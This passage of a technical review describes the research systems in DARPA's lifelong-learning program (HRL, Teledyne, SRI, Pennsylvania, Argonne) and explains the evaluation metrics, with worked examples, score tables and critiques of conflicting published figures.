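HRL did not finish the reflex module. The design had separate parts for predicting an emergency, retrieving a stored response and generating a new one. Pilly writes that the first two needed more research before HRL could join all three into a complete module. The team concentrated on generating responses, and its tests on Atari games assumed a perfect predictor. That assumption removes much of the difficulty, because a real predictor must trigger reflexes early enough to help, but not so often that the car can't drive. Pilly also reports that in CARLA, reflexes prevented collisions with surprise obstacles about 70% of the time, compared with 25%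 for random responses. HRL included a version of the module in STELLAR.

The world model gave mixed results. It predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the chosen action. It can also feed its predictions back into itself to produce imaginary sequences from earlier tasks, which training mixes with new experience. Mixing in these sequences preserved the model's predictions on old Atari games, but the network that used those predictions to play did not improve consistently. Pilly suggests that the design may not suit games with a fixed set of separate actions. He also points out that HRL trained the playing network by gradient descent, whereas the original world-model research used an evolutionary method. The experiment also did not test the whole system for forgetting, because it assumed an encoder that could already represent the features of every new task.

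In the driving tasks, STELLAR received no label for the current task, so it had to work out from the images whether to drive in the correct lane or the opposite one. But CARLA always started the vehicle in the right-hand lane, and the differences between images did not lead to enough exploration for STELLAR to discover when the other lane earned a reward.

For M21, the last evaluation, HRL moved from CARLA to MiniGrid, a simple grid world that describes nearby objects in number codes instead of pictures. HRL left out five components:

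- neurogenesis, because it needed too much computing
- attention, because there were no images to attend to
- reflexes, because there were no images and no way to brake
- the instinct network, because the groups taking part had agreed not to train anything beforehand
- the Modulated Hebbian Network, because HRL had not tuned it enough

HRL added the Context-Skill Model and the Plastic Neuromodulated Network only in a follow-up test. It also replaced generated replays with stored ones, because the codes changed too abruptly for the world model to predict. The final evaluation therefore provides little evidence about most of STELLAR's distinctive components.

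Pilly advises later teams to try combinations in simple environments first and to tune each component inside the full system. He also recommends protecting a skill only once the system has learned it reasonably well, since preserving a poor one very likely interferes with later learning.

### Teledyne: learning from a mismatch

In Teledyne's Uncertainty-Modulated Learning (UML), the mismatch between expectation and input determines whether the system learns. UML extends Adaptive Resonance Theory, Stephen Grossberg's model of how a network can form new categories without destroying old ones.

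A single feature is enough to illustrate the central test. Suppose the system recognises vehicles by length, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every sedan so far has measured between 0.6 and 0.7. That range is the sedan template. If a new vehicle measures 0.8, including it would stretch the range to 0.6–0.8, a width of 0.2. The fit is 1 minus this width, or 0.8. If the threshold is 0.75, the vehicle counts as a sedan and the template stretches. If the new vehicle instead measured 0.2, including it would stretch the range to 0.2–0.7, and the fit would be 0.5. UML would then leave the sedan template unchanged and try the next category.

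If no category fits, UML applies a second test of similarity to what it has already learned. If that fails too, it creates a new category, which takes only one example. When someone supplies a label that contradicts the chosen category, UML raises the threshold and searches again.

Other tests check whether the detector has found a real object, whether the object is relevant, and whether it appears consistently over time. They help prevent a brief glitch in a faulty sensor from becoming a permanent category. New knowledge mostly goes into templates that match it or into new ones, which protects unrelated templates, but the number of templates can keep growing. Teledyne therefore built a separate component to reorganise the stored templates and save memory.

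The complete system had six components. Missouri's component identified the current task and passed this context to UML. Irvine and San Diego developed a sleep-inspired component to select and consolidate knowledge offline, but Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that it was not ready in time for the evaluations.

### The drone demonstrations

Teledyne had already demonstrated UML twice in simulation during Phase 1. In Phase 1a, a drone trained to recognise sedans and vans only from ground level misclassified sedans as vans when it viewed them from 30 metres up. It descended until it could identify them confidently, then climbed again while tracking each car. It used the label it had assigned near the ground as the correct answer for learning the unfamiliar views from above. It learned vans the same way at a second intersection, then returned to the first and still recognised the sedans.

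At a third intersection, the drone encountered two fire trucks, which it had never seen before. It learned them as two separate unknown objects, and a human operator then merged them under one name. In a preparatory experiment, accuracy on fire trucks rose from 0% to 42% after a few examples, while accuracy on sedans and vans did not change.

In Phase 1b the drone also had to choose whether to count, avoid or ignore each object. The right choice depended on height, since a traffic light is an obstacle at 5 metres but harmless at 25. When the drone came within 5 metres of a patio umbrella, a proximity alarm started a set flight pattern, during which the drone learned what the umbrella looked like and at which heights to avoid it. It did the same with a traffic light. Later it recognised both from a distance and climbed over them, and it could still identify and count vehicles.

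Aguilar-Simon and colleagues call this self-supervised learning, and humans labelled no objects during the flights except the fire trucks. However, the simulator tracked every object and gave it a unique identity, which a real drone would have to establish for itself. Engineers had programmed the avoidance manoeuvre and the alarm in advance. In a preparatory test, the system chose the right action 82.7% of the time as it learned and 99.1% afterwards, but the second figure comes from the data it had trained on.

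### SRI: learning awake, consolidating asleep

SRI's Eigentask framework defines a skill as a generator that produces typical inputs for the skill, a test of whether the skill applies to a given input, and a policy that chooses the action. The generator lets the system practise an old skill without storing all the experience behind it. The test lets the system keep several skills and use the one that suits the situation.

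*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Sur, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's StarCraft system, which alternates between two phases. During the wake phase, an ordinary reinforcement learner plays the current game and stores its observations, actions and rewards. This learner doesn't need to remember earlier games, because a second network holds the long-term skills.

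During the sleep phase, that second network learns to imitate the wake learner's choices in recent experience. To counter forgetting, it also trains on imaginary observations from a generative model of earlier games, labeled with the actions its own old policy would choose. The generator trains on the same mixture of recent and generated observations so that it can still produce old situations.

The sleep network also helps with the next game, choosing more than 80% of the actions at first and fewer than 20% by halfway through the wake phase. If the new game resembles an old one, the learner starts with sensible moves instead of random ones. If the system has several stored policies, it tries them on a small sample and uses the one that earns the most reward.

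SRI designed the framework so partners could plug in their own methods. One method detects when the game has changed and starts a sleep phase, since the system isn't told when the task changes. A second compresses stored experience so more of it fits in memory. A third estimates how dangerous a situation is and favours safe situations for replay.

In some designs, generated replay alone was not enough. Sur and colleagues found that the system could still drift when it replayed compressed internal features, and that keeping some real examples reduced the drift. HRL also ended up relying on some real experience when it switched to stored replays in MiniGrid, though for a different reason.

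### Pennsylvania and Argonne

Pennsylvania's household robot used factorised models, which split what the system has learned into a part shared across tasks and a small part for each task. For a controller with 1,000 weights, for example, the system might store 10 shared patterns of 1,000 weights each and build every controller as a weighted sum of them. A new task then needs only 10 new numbers instead of 1,000, if the existing patterns suit it. If they don't, the system has to change the patterns or add more, and changing them can damage old tasks. Factorisation therefore reduces the risk of forgetting but doesn't remove it. The shared patterns also make transfer between tasks part of the design.

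Argonne's system took its structure from insect brains and used local learning rules. Standard training works out how every weight contributed to the final error by sending information back through the whole network. Under a local rule, a connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins, sometimes with a general signal such as reward. Local rules suit small, low-power chips because they need much less communication, but they use little information about how each change will affect the final result.

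### From simulator to product

Teledyne reported the most progress towards practical use. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues rate each application by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in operation). They give a 7 to the transfer of UML into Astrocyte, Teledyne's own machine-vision software, and a 6 to 7 to a system that sorts recyclable waste on a conveyor belt. That system's original classifier was about 90% accurate on a few types of object but much less accurate on 27 types, where UML reached about 88%.

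The military uses were less advanced. Teledyne tested UML as the final stage of a system that identifies targets in radar images, and reports accuracy gains of up to 30% in unfamiliar conditions. For another DARPA program, on machine learning that can assess its own competence, UML predicted with about 80% accuracy whether an existing network would classify new images correctly, but that work ended early. These ratings and results all come from Teledyne. Its list includes both completed transfers and future opportunities, and two other DARPA programs are listed only as candidates.

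HRL's plans were mostly proposals, and Pilly suggests cars that adapt to a driver's daily commute or learn from the moments when the driver takes over, and autopilots that adjust to new weather or a different aircraft. By the end of the project, HRL had two patents, one on neurogenesis and one on attention-based selective plasticity. It had also committed several years of its own research money to developing the world model further, so that a self-driving car could learn from a single example of a situation absent from its training.

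## How the systems were tested and what the tests showed

The five system groups worked on different tasks in different simulators, and each measured success differently. Teledyne, for example, counted correctly identified vehicles, while HRL added up the reward a car earned on each trip. The test team at APL needed metrics that would work for all five groups. Alexander New and three colleagues described these in *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022), and the team published software to calculate them.

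### A simulated lifetime

A test run, called a "lifetime", alternated between learning blocks and evaluation blocks. In a learning block, the system practised one task. In an evaluation block, it attempted every task in the lifetime, including those it had not yet practised, and could not change its weights. Each lifetime began with an evaluation block to record how well the system did before it had learned anything.

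At M12 the groups used either four tasks once each or two tasks in alternation. From M15 they used three tasks with two variants each, such as driving in clear weather and in rain. In a "condensed" lifetime, the system learned each variant in one long block. In a "dispersed" lifetime, it had the same amount of practice split into three shorter blocks, with other tasks in between. HRL's condensed lifetimes had six learning blocks, each equal to about 38 minutes of simulated driving, and its dispersed lifetimes had 18 blocks a third as long.

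Scores depend on luck and on the order of the tasks, so each group ran many lifetimes with the tasks in random order. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes per test and suspect that even this is too few.

### The five metrics

| Metric | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Score on an old task now − score just after the system last practised it | 0 |
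| Forward transfer | Score on an unpractised task after learning another task ÷ score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on an old task after learning a new task ÷ score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score during all practice on a task ÷ a single-task expert's total for the same amount of practice | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (Learner's peak score ÷ expert's peak score) × (expert's practice to reach its peak ÷ learner's practice to reach its peak) | 1 |

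The software averages each metric over the tasks, or pairs of tasks, in a lifetime. A result above the threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning.

Suppose a car learns to brake on dry roads and then on snow, and its score is the percentage of stops it judges correctly.

| Evaluation | Dry roads | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 |
| After learning dry roads | 80 | 15 |
| After learning snow | 72 | 60 |

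Performance maintenance is 72 − 80 = −8, so the car fails that measure. It passes on forward transfer, which is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, because practice on dry roads helped a little on snow. It fails on backward transfer, which is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9.

The other two metrics use scores recorded during practice. Suppose the car scores 15, 45, 60 and 60 in four equal stretches of practice on snow, and an expert trained only on snow scores 10, 30, 50 and 60. The totals are 180 and 150, so relative performance is 180/150, or 1.2. Both peak at 60, but the car gets there after three stretches and the expert after four, so sample efficiency is (60/60) × (4/3), or about 1.33. If the car only matched its expert on dry roads, where it had no earlier task to draw on, it would average 1.1 for relative performance and 1.17 for sample efficiency across the two tasks. It would pass three metrics and fail the two that concern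 memory.

Maintenance and backward transfer diverge over longer lifetimes, though they look redundant here. If ten more tasks each lowered the car's score on dry roads by one point, backward transfer would stay close to 0.99 even though the score had dropped ten points in total.

A high sample efficiency score can mean that a learner improved quickly or that it stopped improving early. For example, a learner that plateaus at half the expert's level in a tenth of the time scores 0.5 × 10 = 5.

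### Scores by system

The averages and standard deviations in the table come from Baker and colleagues. The numbers of lifetimes for Pennsylvania, Teledyne and Argonne, and for SRI's condensed test, are inferred from the published averages, standard deviations and t values.

| System and test | Lifetimes | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
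|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, classifying objects | 36 | −0.44 ± 1.12 | 1.01 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.94 ± 0.26 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Pennsylvania, finding objects | 11 | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 3.11 ± 2.36 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Teledyne | 12 | 0.56 ± 1.0 | 11.69 ± 0.5 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 2.74 ± 1.7 |
| HRL, condensed | 33 | −0.24 ± 5.73 | 10.02 ± 4.92 (probably 12.01) | 1.19 ± 0.26 | 2.49 ± 1.31 | 10.02 ± 13.88 |
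| HRL, dispersed | 30 | −2.21 ± 3.16 | 10.71 ± 2.78 | 1.10 ± 0.15 | 1.85 ± 0.71 | 6.25 ± 3.12 |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | 13 | −4 ± 11 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 12 | 15 ± 10 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 5 ± 3.4 | 5.8 ± 1 |
| SRI, condensed | 15 | −3.05 ± 1.76 | 1.42 ± 0.11 | 1.0 ± 0.03 | 1.17 ± 0.11 | 16.18 ± 5.19 |
| SRI, alternating | 12 | −6.13 ± 7.31 | 1.85 ± 1.38 | 0.87 ± 0.27 | 0.91 ± 0.13 | 5.89 ± 3.19 |

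Baker and colleagues analysed 18 configurations, including early versions and experiments with altered components. Forward transfer was significantly above its threshold in 13 of them, but maintenance was significantly above its threshold in only 3. Two were versions of Teledyne's system, and the third was Argonne's algorithm in Roundworld, a simplified environment that Argonne built. The same algorithm's maintenance score averaged −4 in the more complex L2Explorer.

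Baker and colleagues find this gap unsurprising because maintenance measures stability and forward transfer measures plasticity. But the two metrics had a correlation of 0.06 across their results, so systems that transferred more did not generally forget more. A likelier reason is that maintenance is the harder test. A system fails it if it loses any performance on a task it has learned, but passes forward transfer if it shows any reliable improvement on its first attempt at a task it hasn't trained on.

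The double-digit values for forward transfer also need careful interpretation. Teledyne's 11.69 could mean a rise from 5% to 58% or from 0.5% to 5.8%. Teledyne had removed the pretraining from its learning component by M12, so the system probably started close to zero. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues also changed the underlying score from accuracy to precision at M15, because accuracy had levelled off near its maximum. Precision counted only the objects that the system identified confidently, so answering "unknown" did not lower the score.

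### Experiments on the systems

Pennsylvania's household robot improved the most between evaluations. At M12 it used intrinsic motivation, which rewards a robot for exploring, and the team expected this to help it reuse knowledge. Its maintenance score was −60.1, apparently over only four lifetimes. The team then switched to factorised models, and maintenance rose to −14.0 at M15. After further tuning it reached 4.4 at M18, while forward transfer rose from 0.89 to 3.11 over the same period. The 4.4 was not significantly above zero, given its spread of 11.3, but the severe forgetting had clearly ended. The robot still learned each task less well than an expert trained only on that task. Baker and colleagues suggest that the realistic interiors made the tasks harder than those in the method's original tests.

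In the Pennsylvania team's classification experiments, a meta-learning method learned about twice as efficiently as the factorised method (3.40 against 1.61), but its maintenance score was much lower (−20.81 against −0.44). The team chose the factorised method for its stability.

HRL tested whether its system protected old skills too strongly. In 15 dispersed lifetimes, it cut the stiffness of SCP++, one of the system's protective components, to a tenth of its normal value. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07 and maintenance from −2.73 to 0.26, although the change in maintenance narrowly missed statistical significance. HRL had predicted these gains because short learning blocks leave skills half-learned and not yet worth protecting. Sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23, but this may overstate the loss, since a system that keeps improving for longer also reaches its peak later.

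Other HRL experiments contradicted the team's expectations. Pilly reports that removing SCP++ from the M18 system did not increase forgetting in condensed lifetimes, and raised backward transfer from 1.15 to 1.85. Adding more generated replays worsened maintenance, which fell from 1.33 to −3.31 at ten times the normal number. The Plastic Neuromodulated Network was expected to help transfer, but removing it had no significant effect.

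SRI's group tested its system with the sleep phase started either on a fixed schedule or by a statistical detector when the game changed. In condensed lifetimes, maintenance was −5.68 with the schedule and −0.53 with the detector. In lifetimes with pairs of games, it was −5.40 and −1.93. Baker and colleagues call the gain significant, but they label the table's spreads as standard errors, and errors of that size would put the gain within the range of chance. The claim makes more sense if the spreads are standard deviations, as in the paper's other tables. SRI's ordinary learner, which had no sleep phase, scored −3.41 in condensed lifetimes, so the fixed schedule was no improvement there.

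At Teledyne, the component that reorganises stored knowledge raised forward transfer from 10.47 to 11.69 and lowered maintenance from 1.68 to 0.56.

### DARPA's targets

DARPA also set targets, which were well above the thresholds for most metrics. DARPA's M18 targets appear below, with scores from the two groups that compared their results with the targets in their final reports.

| Metric | Target | HRL, M18 | Teledyne, M18 |
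|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 6 | −1.92 | 0.56 |
| Forward transfer | 3 | 11.62 | 11.69 |
| Backward transfer | 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Relative performance | 1.9 | 2.37 | 1.03 |
| Sample efficiency | 2.4 | 18.17 | 2.74 |

HRL beat three of the five targets and Teledyne beat two. Both missed the two targets for old skills. These were demanding, because a maintenance score of 6 means that old skills improve by an average of six points while the system is practising something else. Argonne's average scores were above all five targets in Roundworld, but in L2Explorer only its transfer scores were above target.

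The summary of HRL's final report gives gains of about 25% in performance, 7.5 times in learning efficiency and 3.5 times in forward transfer "relative to conventional machine learning Single Task Experts". Pilly's later chapter shows that these are margins over DARPA's targets, so HRL's scores relative to the experts were much higher than the summary suggests. Relative performance was 2.37, which is 25% above the target of 1.9, and sample efficiency was 18.17, about 7.6 times the target of 2.4. Forward transfer was 11.62, about 3.9 times its target rather than the 3.5 in the summary.

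From M12, HRL trained each expert with STELLAR's own architecture, but on only one task. The relative performance of 2.37 therefore measures how much STELLAR gained from practising several tasks, not whether it would beat a good conventional driving program.

### The final evaluation

In M21, every group used the same grid-world environment, MiniGrid, with the same 18 task variants and task sequences. HRL ran 100 lifetimes of each type and compared STELLAR with a baseline that had no lifelong-learning components.

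| Metric | STELLAR, condensed | Baseline, condensed | STELLAR, dispersed | Baseline, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | −9.39 | −33.51 | −4.32 | −20.97 |
| Forward transfer (contrast) | 0.014 | −0.009 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Backward transfer (contrast) | −0.013 | −0.060 | −0.007 | −0.029 |
| Relative performance | 2.47 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.86 |
| Sample efficiency | 17.46 | 16.04 | 20.20 | 21.13 |

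M21 replaced the transfer ratio with a contrast, which is the difference between two scores divided by their sum and has a threshold of 0. The invented car's forward transfer would be (15 − 10) ÷ (15 + 10) = 0.2. STELLAR's 0.014 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.03, a much smaller gain than the twelvefold one in the driving simulator.

STELLAR forgot far less than the baseline, which is the best evidence in HRL's report that its methods work. Much of this improvement came from SCP++: when HRL removed it in ten lifetimes, maintenance fell from −5.18 to −40.98. Removing it had done no harm at M18, and Pilly attributes the difference to tuning. STELLAR also did better in dispersed lifetimes than in condensed ones, the reverse of its earlier pattern. Pilly hypothesizes that this came from a change for M21 that made the system protect a skill only once the skill had reached a minimum score.

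The baseline's other scores raise more doubt about the metrics. This plain network lost a third of the scale to forgetting, yet it easily passed relative performance and sample efficiency, and in dispersed lifetimes its relative performance was significantly better than STELLAR's. HRL's baseline at M9 had also passed forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency while scoring −12.28 for maintenance. When tasks resemble each other, any network that keeps training will benefit from earlier practice. Most of the passes in Baker and colleagues' results are for these three metrics, and without a baseline they are little evidence of what the lifelong-learning components contributed.

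### Conflicts in the published figures

Baker and colleagues give two totals for the results that met their thresholds, 52 of 90 in the text and 45 of 85 in a caption. A recount of their significance tests, at the 5% level, gives 49 of 90:

- 3 for maintenance
- 13 for forward transfer
- 9 for backward transfer
- 10 for relative performance
- 14 for sample efficiency

Counting passes by p-value alone would give 60, but 11 of those, all Pennsylvania's, are for scores significantly below the threshold. The figure of 45 of 85 would fit a count made before the team added an eighteenth configuration with four passes, but the figure of 52 remains unexplained.

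The t values listed for Teledyne's system without its reorganising component match the averages of the full system, so the two rows may have been swapped. If so, the total would still be 49, but the full system's backward transfer, at 1.00, would have met the threshold without significantly exceeding it.

HRL's forward transfer in condensed lifetimes also appears as both 10.02 and 12.01. The higher figure is probably right, because it fits the published t value and the statement that every metric was lower in dispersed lifetimes, where forward transfer was 10.71. The 10.02 may be a copying error, since it is identical to the sample efficiency in the same table.

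### Criticisms from the evaluators

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds "can certainly over-penalize" a system, because meeting them requires perfect memory and no interference between tasks. A fairer standard would need to account for how hard each task is and how much the tasks have in common, and nobody knew how to calculate that. In some cases the researchers could not tell whether a sequence of tasks was learnable. They included every run, even those in which the system learned nothing. Such a system would have nothing to forget and could score a perfect 0 for maintenance. Pilly therefore recommends reading maintenance together with relative performance, which Baker and colleagues consider their most robust metric.

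Scores calculated as ratios could become very large when the starting score was close to zero. HRL first reported forward transfer of 123.59 and 382.98 for its M12 system, but its later tables give 14.76 and 27.11 for the same system in the same two tests. The test team had begun smoothing the scores and shifting them away from zero, which would reduce such values. Relative performance in one of those tests also fell from 1.07 to 0.97, which changed the result from a pass to a fail.

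The program dropped a sixth metric, performance recovery, after the M12 evaluation. It was meant to show whether a system regained a lost skill faster each time the task returned. It was calculated by fitting a line through the amounts of practice a system needed to regain its old score after each drop. Some systems never regained the old score, and noise in the scores made it hard to say when others had. Teledyne's M12 result was −31.88 with a spread of 61.81.

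The evaluators also left the use of computing resources out of the main metrics, although their definition of lifelong learning requires a system to keep learning with limited memory and time. In a rough side study, preliminary versions of the systems took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long per unit of experience when learning several tasks as when learning one. These figures include time spent running the simulator as well as time spent learning, and they don't show whether a system's memory use would keep growing over a longer life.
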